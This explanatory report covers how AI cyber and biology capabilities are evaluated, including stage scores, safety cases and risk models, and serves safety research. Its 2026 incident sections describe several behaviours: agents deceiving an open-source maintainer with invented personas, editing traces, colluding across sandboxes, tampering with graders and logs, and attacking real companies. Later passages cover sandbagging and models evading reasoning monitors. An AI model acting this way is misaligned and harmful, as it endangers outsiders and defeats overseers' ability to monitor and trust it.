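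Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, possibly because watching someone handle cells teaches a beginner more than reading a description.

Plans can also understate how much a model helps. A person in a laboratory can tell the model what went wrong and ask what to try next, but a written exercise ends when someone hands in the plan, so grading the plan misses any help with troubleshooting. In the trial, however, people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

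### Later models and other users

The trial's results apply to models that are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that AI could do, and mention newer biology systems that make fewer errors with DNA sequences. Those errors affected cloning, the task where AI showed no benefit. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus, but only 4 of those succeeded at cloning. If a better model had helped the other ten succeed at cloning, 18% of the group would have completed the core tasks, nearly three times the rate without AI.

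That figure is an upper limit, because some of the ten may have failed for reasons a model can't fix, such as running out of time. It still suggests that the hardest task was difficult partly because people lacked correct information, which later models could supply, and not only because they lacked practical skill. RAND's two cyber studies found a large change when an agent replaced a chatbot. A similar change would be harder to achieve in biology, since an agent can run a command itself but still needs a person or a machine to do the laboratory work.

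Novices are also only one group of possible users, and a trained helper or automated equipment could supply the skill they lack. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. Scientists already have much of the practical skill that sceptics rely on as a barrier, so a trial with beginners provides almost no evidence of how much a model helps them.

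### Anthropic's assessments in autumn 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds that roughly separate these concerns. CB-1 covers help with making existing chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

The two decisions use stage evidence differently. For CB-1, Anthropic assumes that the model is dangerous and adds safeguards, so it does not need proof that a novice could succeed in the lab. The null result from Hong and colleagues did not change this approach. For CB-2, Anthropic relies on evidence of the model's weaknesses. It had considered several weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5.1 disqualifying, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. Anthropic argues that these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce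 human experts.

This weakness is reassuring only if attackers cannot make up for it themselves. Few could supply the judgement of a leading scientist, but a team that already includes such a scientist needs the model only for the other tasks.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

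*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to write research reports within 16 hours. The two scenarios involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. But no report written with any model has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility so far. Mythos 5.2 often cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

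Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Such opinions should be treated with caution, because people in the laboratory trial who had not used AI expected more from it than those who had. The graders' estimate is more useful, but it measures the time needed to write a report. The low feasibility scores suggest that much of that time would have gone into ideas that do not work.

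Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold. He also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' typical failures, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

Palisade's replication results show why that doubt is reasonable. The success rate for full runs jumped within three months, once a newer Claude model had largely overcome the last weak stage. Evaluators in biology have no full runs to count, so they would have to notice such a change in the weak stage itself. An average over many tests could rise only slightly even if that stage improved a great deal.

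Evaluators could reduce the problem by deciding beforehand which result would count as a warning, for example a feasibility score of 5 out of 10 from any team. They could also let the teams correct the model's known mistakes, to see how much of the weakness remains. Neither step would show what the next model will be able to do, and a team with months to work may find a fix that nobody finds in 16 hours.

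## Agents that went outside the planned route in 2026

The designers of a simulated network decide which machines belong to the exercise and score what an agent does to them. In July 2026, agents in cyber tests at AISI and OpenAI acted against people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had done the same.

### AISI's July incident

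AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs from a comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and had given the agents access to the open internet. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against outsiders. Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

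| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages to real people and left instructions where other AI tools might follow them. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, and concluded that the agent was still trying to solve the range.

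In a number of runs, AISI's prompt wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. This probably contributed to the agents' behavior, since it left them to choose between giving up and going beyond the task. It cannot be the whole explanation, because agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had also not told agents to leave outsiders alone. It had been unclear whether models needed to be told this, since developers already train them to respect such limits.

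One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts and material it had created. Later agents found and used them.

AISI's security staff noticed the problem when data left a testing system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

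### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Earlier in July, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation had cooperated on a much larger scale. Over several days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The investigators focused on 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific's 2026 repost of their report.

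*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Each agent was in its own sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the evaluation they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

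On 19 July, according to OpenAI, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI noticed the activity that day and stopped its cyber evaluations.

Any score these agents obtained by cheating would have overstated their ability to write exploits. It would also have left out their demonstrated ability to organise across hundreds of sandboxes and break into a real company, which no task in the evaluation was meant to measure.

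### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems. It later found a fourth, from January, and then searched about 481 million records without finding another as serious. All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. None of the prompts stated which systems were part of the exercise.

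Anthropic describes the incidents as follows.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a real company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts after deciding that it was on a replica of the internet. It stopped when it realised that it was not.
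- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

Anthropic at first regarded these incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gave a similar explanation. Anthropic later decided that it had relied too much on the models' own statements. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly identified incoming evidence as real at only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task.

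### Routes outside the exercise

Palisade's agents skipped an expected login, and the Astra models found an unplanned route through a network. These routes stayed inside the systems under test, but in the July incidents, agents also tried to use a software maintainer, a public code library and the computers that scored them.

Attacking a target through its software suppliers is a familiar method, as in the SolarWinds case. An analyst drawing an attack tree for a real company would probably have included it. A designer listing the steps through a self-contained range has no reason to include it, because the range has no outside suppliers. The list can therefore be complete for the exercise and still omit a route that matters in practice.

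The Mythos 5 incident in Anthropic's tests suggests that even a planned step can take an agent outside the test environment. A document in the exercise mentioned that an employee regularly installed a certain package, which did not yet exist in the public library. Publishing a package under that name may have been the intended solution, although Anthropic is not sure. If it was, the model found the right step but published the package to the real library.

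Evaluators also have to decide how to score such routes. If AISI's agent had solved the range by deceiving the maintainer, evaluators assessing misuse would have reason to count that as a success, since a criminal would not respect the limits of the exercise. But it would provide no evidence that the agent could complete the planned steps. Evaluators could preserve both findings by reporting the two kinds of success separately.

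### Runs that influenced one another

The runs in AISI's and OpenAI's tests were not independent. Resetting the target between runs would have prevented the carry-over that RAND saw, but it does not remove messages from a public website.

Sharing a route between runs can greatly raise a score. Suppose an agent working alone has a 2% chance of finding a certain route, and an evaluator does 100 runs one after another. If the runs are separate, an average of two will succeed. If the first agent to find the route posts instructions that every later agent can use, the average rises to 57, even though the model is no better at finding the route.

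An attacker using many copies of a model could let them share what they learn, and 57% would then be a better forecast than 2%. An evaluator needs to know whether the test represents that situation or one in which each copy works alone. Running some agents in strict isolation and others with a deliberate, contained way to communicate would measure both.

For the same reason, the nine Mythos 5 runs do not establish that the model goes out of bounds in about 21% of independent attempts. Some of the later agents might have stayed within the task if they had not found the earlier agent's material.

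Runs can also fail in the same way without any contact between them. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company four times because each run contained the same misleading name. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in any of its four incidents. Four runs with one shared cause are much weaker evidence of how often a model makes such mistakes than four runs on unrelated tasks would be.

### What a model will attempt

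Tests of individual kill-chain stages usually measure whether a model can do something when told to. This is reasonable for misuse, where a person has already decided to attack. When nobody has ordered an attack, its probability is the chance that the model attempts it multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds.

A less capable model can be more dangerous if it attempts unasked attacks more often. If a model attempts an unasked attack in 1% of runs and succeeds in 80% of its attempts, 0.8% of runs contain a successful attack. For a model that makes an attempt in 20% of runs and succeeds in 20% of them, the figure would be 4%. A table of stage scores would still rank the first model as more dangerous.

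Anthropic tried to measure attempts by simulating parts of the incidents. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In separate simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

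These rates are hard to apply to real systems. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, and they might have held back on the real internet. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence even if the model has written that it is in a simulation.

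Anthropic's experiments with edited records of the Python library incident support that advice. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. With added evidence that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package there.

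Testing behaviour in short pieces can mislead in the same way as splitting an attack into stages. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied how many turns the model took afterwards.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

An evaluator who checked obedience immediately after giving the instruction would have recorded a rate of 90%. Three turns later the rate had fallen by more than half, while the original run contained 1,881 actions. The replays began when the model was already pursuing a harmful plan, so an agent starting fresh might respond better. Even so, a short test of whether a model respects limits gives little assurance that it will respect them in a run that lasts a day.

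### The links that held

Agents took no unsanctioned action in 112 of AISI's 122 runs, and AISI found no real-world harm from the other ten. The most serious attempts failed. The maintainer recognised the malicious code and refused to approve it, despite pressure from invented people. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's other systems.

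The maintainer's refusal is an example of the defender's rule from Lockheed Martin's kill chain. The agent needed approval, so one person could stop the attack. But AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow, because it depended on people being vigilant. A tired or hurried maintainer might have accepted the code, and an agent that can approach many projects needs only one maintainer to accept.

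Anthropic believes that, in its worst incident, all fifteen machines that installed the malicious package belonged to security companies checking new software in isolated environments. The library removed the package within an hour, but Mythos 5 took its next step using login details from one of these scanners, which were meant to catch malicious packages.

The test conditions also explain part of what happened. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The public model Claude Fable 5 has cyber filters that would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. These are good reasons not to apply the rates to ordinary use, although agents in company research may also run with wide access and few filters.

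Adding more defences helps less if they share a weakness. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run. It missed the Python library incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The same mistaken conclusion had let the agent continue, so an analyst could not treat the two failures as independent. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

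### Testing without open internet access

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing after making three changes. It had tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring of evaluations as they run, and revised how it designs tests and their environments.

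AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, which it used to allow by default in cyber tests. The monitoring is meant to flag or block actions outside the task while the agent is still working. AISI also promised extra checks that each task is correctly described and solvable by the intended route, which would address the faulty prompts. Its designers must assume that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and limit the possible damage in advance. Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

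In October, agents in an outside company's evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, according to Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. They reached no private data. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends using login details that expire quickly and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

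These controls make the test somewhat less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because attackers have it, and agents used it to download tools. Someone attacking a company can also look up a newly published flaw, research the staff or approach a supplier. An agent without internet access cannot try routes that depend on these, so its failure would be weaker evidence that a person using the same model would fail.

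Evaluators can restore part of what is missing. They can provide copies of public software libraries, allow downloads from approved sites while blocking uploads, or add simulated employees, as Irregular does in some of its scenarios. However, the designers decide how easy simulated people are to deceive, and this affects the result. If a simulated maintainer approves code too readily, the test exaggerates the danger, and if it always refuses, the agent cannot use that route at all.

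Restricting access can also make a score more accurate, since an agent can no longer look up a published solution or use another agent's notes. So the change may raise or lower a result for reasons unrelated to the model's skill. To compare new models with those it tested before July, AISI would have to retest some of the older ones under the new controls.

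## Stage scores in arguments that a model is safe to release

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to use scores from a test environment to support a claim about harm in the world. The simplest way is an inability argument, which says that the model would be safe even without safeguards because it cannot do what the harm requires. Google relied on one when it judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its critical level for cyberattacks, and Anthropic relies on one when it decides that a model has not reached its higher threshold for biological weapons.

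Developers often left the reasoning implicit. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at GovAI and AISI, 2024) set it out in full for cyberattacks. Safety cases are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries already used them.

### From a feared harm down to a test score

The template breaks one broad claim into narrower ones until it reaches something an evaluator can measure.

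1. Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. That holds both for known kinds of attack and for new kinds.
3. For known kinds, the model does not make even the easiest harmful scenarios possible. In the worked example, a technical person without security expertise wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and the model does not raise that person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
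4. Two sets of CTFs, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them, are good stand-ins for that ability, and their pass marks match what people at each level can do.
5. The results are below the apprentice's mark in every test set-up, and the testers got the model's best performance.

The evidence supports the fifth claim, which the developer uses to argue for the claims above it. Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", or ways a step could fail, but some steps have weaknesses they don't list.

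At the top level of the argument, risks that seem acceptable one by one may not be acceptable together. If ten independent scenarios each carry a 1% chance of a major attack in a year, the chance of at least one attack is nearly 10%. The template assumes that the total risk is acceptable and leaves the developer to justify that assumption. It also sets no numerical limit, because Goemans and colleagues thought that linking test results to such a limit would suggest more rigour than the field had.

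New kinds of attack are a problem for the second claim, since nobody can write a test for an attack nobody has imagined. The developer instead promises to watch for such attacks after release and to withdraw the model if necessary. But harm may occur before the developer responds, withdrawing a product is expensive, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model.

The third claim avoids much testing. If a model cannot help with the easiest scenarios, the developer infers that it cannot help with harder ones. This works only if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models, and 3CB's hidden password showed that this isn't always true. The easiest scenarios also tend to involve beginners, and a model that makes too many mistakes for a beginner to catch might still save an expert weeks of work.

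Stand-in tasks bring back the problem of combining scores. In an invented example, a non-expert solves 20% of the tasks in each of two CTF sets alone and 40% with the model, while an apprentice solves 50%. The non-expert remains below the apprentice's score on both sets. Yet if an attack needs one success of each kind, and the two are independent, the model raises the non-expert's chance of success from 4% to 16%. Goemans and colleagues recognise such interaction effects as a defeater. Another defeater is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on.

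The fifth claim depends on how well evaluators elicit the model's abilities. A hostile state may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software flaws, and so get more out of the same model. The model might also underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of such deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This does not show that Astra does so unprompted, but a developer can no longer dismiss sandbagging as beyond the model's abilities.

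The inability argument is therefore also a chain. If a developer is 90% confident in each of the five claims, given the ones below it, the whole argument has only a 59% chance of holding. A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is faulty, so the remaining 41% is not the chance that the model is dangerous. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false in their template, and suggest attaching probabilities in future work.

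### Putting a dollar figure on the risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to produce the numbers that the template had avoided. Their project, led by the organisation SaferAI, modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated expected losses in a year as a product:

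attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

A model might lead to more attacks without making any attacker more skilled. Goemans and colleagues left this danger for later research, and the first two factors cover it.

The researchers first used crime data, past cases and expert review to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. They split the chance of success into tactics from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and kept only those whose failure would stop the attack. Then they linked each factor to either Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, or BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real flaws from bug bounty programmes. They used five tasks from each benchmark, in order of difficulty, to mark five levels of ability.

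Experts estimated the success rate that corresponds to each level. For example, they estimated how likely a ransomware group would be to break into a small company if it had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were. They then discussed their answers as a group and answered again. The ransomware scenario alone had ten factors, so each expert had to give as many as 50 estimates per round.

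The product thus never uses a benchmark score as a success rate. For example, a model that solves 55% of Cybench is not assumed to have a 55% chance of success at any step of an attack. This is an improvement on multiplying isolated scores, but there are no data to check how the experts translate scores into probabilities.

The researchers asked nine human experts about only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five invented expert personas. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together produced a much larger increase in total risk with the humans' figures than with the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

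To combine the factors, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure. If the experts overestimate each of ten factors by 10%, the estimated loss is 2.6 times what it should be.

With the best models of autumn 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, although neither benchmark tests the manipulation of people. The simulated experts justified that estimate by saying that models could already write personalised emails, a reason that didn't depend on any benchmark score. Estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, which the researchers attribute partly to predictions that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and partly to a flaw in the simulated experts' answers,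 which often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline.

### How the model treats dependence

The chain rule requires the chance of success at each step given success at all earlier steps. Murray and colleagues ask for the chance given success at the previous step, and argue that this is equivalent. It is equivalent if an attacker can reach each step only by completing all the earlier ones. But they acknowledge that real attacks do not always follow the listed order, and Palisade's agents sometimes gained full control of a machine without logging in. In such cases the two probabilities can differ.

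Tying every step to a benchmark captures some of the remaining dependence, because a better AI model raises several success rates together. But the risk model doesn't account for more people attempting attacks as they become more profitable, or for companies spending more on defence as losses grow. It also treats each step as a complete success or failure, and the experts' averages may miss rare disasters.

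The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They consider the results more useful for comparing risks and deciding where new tests or defences would help most.

A critic commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, doubted that the breakdown helps. The critic would instead describe the AI model to security experts and ask what total damage they expect. The experts could then allow for defenders' reactions and other effects that multiplying the stage estimates leaves out. The critic argued that if experts agree on the narrow questions but disagree on the total, the organisers' choice of risk model is hiding the disagreement. SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may be imagining different attacks. But the team conceded that errors in combining the answers might cancel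 the benefit, and it had not compared the two methods. It hopes to use direct estimates to check the detailed ones.

The team's example is nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its first systematic estimate of reactor risk, which critics attacked and the commission partly rejected in 1979. But the study had found that the main risk came from seemingly minor events, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with such events. A study can therefore estimate total risk poorly and still produce a useful list of causes. However, regulators can collect failure data on pumps and valves because these parts stay much the same for years, whereas attackers and AI models change within months.

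### What $36 of computing can change

An evaluator may also measure a stage correctly and still get a score that an attacker can easily beat. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave an agent based on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder a small computing budget and tried five ways to improve it:

- repeating failed attempts
- allowing more turns in each attempt
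- letting the model rewrite its prompt after a failure
- training the model on its own successful runs
- letting the model redesign the agent's way of working

On 36 test tasks from a hacking contest for school pupils, the original agent had an average success rate of 58% in a single attempt. The researchers raised its score to above 81% without giving it hints or using a stronger model. This took eight hours on one H100, a powerful GPU, and cost less than $36 in computing. Rewriting the prompt helped most, because each rewrite could use what went wrong in the previous attempt.

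Training also improved results on new tasks, using five passes through only 33 successful runs. Ten passes made the model's answers less varied, so repeated attempts helped less.

The largest gains require an attacker who can retry freely and recognise success. Someone trying to crack a stolen password file can do both. A login page that locks after several failures allows only a few tries, so the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand. Wei and colleagues therefore want evaluators to assess the two situations separately.

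If the success rate at every stage rises by 40%, the chance of completing the whole chain rises much more. With four independent stages, going from 58% to 81% on each raises the chance of completing an attack from 11% to 43%. The 40% figure may not apply to current models, for which such tasks are easy. The broader finding still applies, because a score describes a model with a particular harness and budget, and an attacker can change both.

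A developer can also change a model without announcing a new one. After a later version of Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower range, AISI noted that its own estimates can change significantly with later iterations of the same model. A safety case that names only the product may therefore rest on tests of an earlier version.

Wei and colleagues recommend increasing retries and turns until the score stops rising, and publishing evidence that it has. That may be impossible for long attacks, since *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau at 100 million tokens. An evaluator can instead report the whole curve. METR (2026) describes measures that plot an agent's score against money, tokens or time spent and compare it with the same curve for a human. A reader could then see what an attacker with $100 or $10,000 might achieve. This takes many more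 runs, and the curve still stops at the most money, tokens or time the evaluator tested.

### Starting midway and helping a stuck agent

When a model rarely completes a full attack, an evaluator may see no successes at all. Suppose an attack has three stages, and the model succeeds at each 10% of the time once it has completed the earlier ones. It would complete the whole attack once in 1,000 runs on average. If the evaluator instead ran each stage separately 100 times, they could expect about ten successes at each.

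Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this method in 2024. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested it on ten tasks whose true success rates they could measure. They started runs from points the agent had reached in earlier runs, so the results were conditional rates. Phuong and colleagues had started from a solution written by a person, which gives an isolated score instead.

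The method gave steadier estimates from fewer runs. It was also accurate when agents had to pass every milestone in the planned order, with only one true rate outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten true rates fell outside because the method consistently underestimated success. Agents had found the answer without following the milestones, even though the researchers had chosen tasks with a strong natural sequence. Underestimating success is dangerous in a safety argument because it makes a model look less capable than it is.

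AISI plans to test the next Zero Energy range from two starting points. This limits the problem, because the agent can choose its own route after each start, but it requires a second set of runs.

Another proposal was to have an expert guide the agent. At each step the model offers several possible actions, ranked from most to least likely, and the expert picks the first useful one. The agent's estimated success rate is the product of one factor per step: 1/2 if the expert picks the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. An agent whose first choice is right at all ten steps of a task needs no help, yet its estimated success rate is 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found almost no relation between these estimates and the true rates.

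Runs with human help are still informative if the evaluator does not try to turn them into one probability. When an agent fails a stage, a person can complete that stage and let the agent continue. The evaluator then reports where the agent needed help and how it did afterwards. This takes an expert's time, and the person may leave things in better order than the agent would have. AISI let a security researcher steer a model on AISI's own cloud platform, but did so to find weaknesses rather than to score the model.

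### Full runs and more than one route

Evaluators now commonly test models on both single tasks and full runs. In its report on Mythos Preview, AISI described even expert-level CTFs as tests of specific skills in isolation. The model solved 73% of them, and AISI also reported its results on a full run, The Last Ones. Google added simulated attacks to its CTFs, and Irregular tests OpenAI's models on single tasks and longer scenarios. Using both kinds of test can show whether a model lacks a skill or fails to combine the skills it has.

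The main drawback is construction time, since a range that takes months to build may last for only one round of tests, as Zero Energy did. An evaluator with only a few ranges also cannot tell whether a failure comes from a general weakness or from something peculiar to one network.

Quantitative models can include several routes with less work. Murray and colleagues use an "OR" when an attacker can try every technique and a "CHOICE" when there is time or opportunity for only one. If two independent techniques work 30% and 20% of the time, the chance of success is 44% under "OR" and at most 30% under "CHOICE". But every added technique needs more estimates, and they rejected full attack trees partly because experts could not supply so many. Their model allows alternatives within a step but keeps a single sequence of steps, so it leaves out attacks that skip a step. Ranges without a planned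 route, such as Zero Energy, can reveal these shortcuts.

### Ranges of uncertainty and forecasts

A release decision should also account for how little a few failed runs prove. Evaluators would need to see a model fail 59 independent runs in a row to show with 95% confidence that its success rate on a range is below 5%. At the roughly $85 AISI paid for a long run with Claude Opus 4.6, those runs would cost about $5,000, which is little for a company releasing a major model.

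Repeated runs do not make up for having few tasks. AISI developed HiBayES, a statistical method for data in which many runs share a task and many tasks share a subject. Ordinary methods often ignore this grouping and can make results look more certain than they are. Even a well-calculated uncertainty range covers only the conditions tested, so it does not account for a better harness or a route nobody tried. Wide ranges also make decisions harder, unless the developer has said beforehand whether the middle or the upper end will be used for the decision.

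Forecasting could give a developer time to prepare before the model's weakest stage stops being a barrier. Suppose that stage takes an expert eight hours, and the model can now do similar tasks that take an expert one hour. Its time horizon must double three times, which would take 24 months at AISI's first estimate of the doubling time and 14 months at its second. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, which would have cut the 14-month warning in half.

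Epoch AI's trend combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test exploit writing, so it could not predict when a model will learn to avoid detection. The weakest stage may also change, as it did in Palisade's replication tests. AISI publishes trends but said that the evidence does not show when AI will reach specific thresholds or how it will perform against defended company systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

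### Release when inability is no longer plausible

A developer can also act before the evidence is complete. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the company's Critical cyber threshold, and began strengthening its safeguards. This reverses the burden of proof in an inability argument, which requires evidence that the model will fail. Under a precautionary rule, the developer adds safeguards once success is plausible, and high scores on a few stages can be enough to show that. However, some models will get expensive safeguards they do not need.

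OpenAI's threshold also avoids some of the difficulty of combining stages. A model qualifies if it can carry out whole attacks, but also if it can only find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and people would have to do the rest of the attack.

Once OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, it needed other grounds for releasing the model. Goemans and colleagues mention two: control (safeguards prevent the harm) and trustworthiness (the model behaves well even though it could cause harm). OpenAI uses both. It encrypts stored copies of Astra, trained the model to resist jailbreaks and monitors all its use of tools. It reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

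Safeguards can also fail together. If training and monitoring each stop 90% of harmful attempts, 1% get through if their failures are independent, but 10% if both fail on the same attempts. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it.
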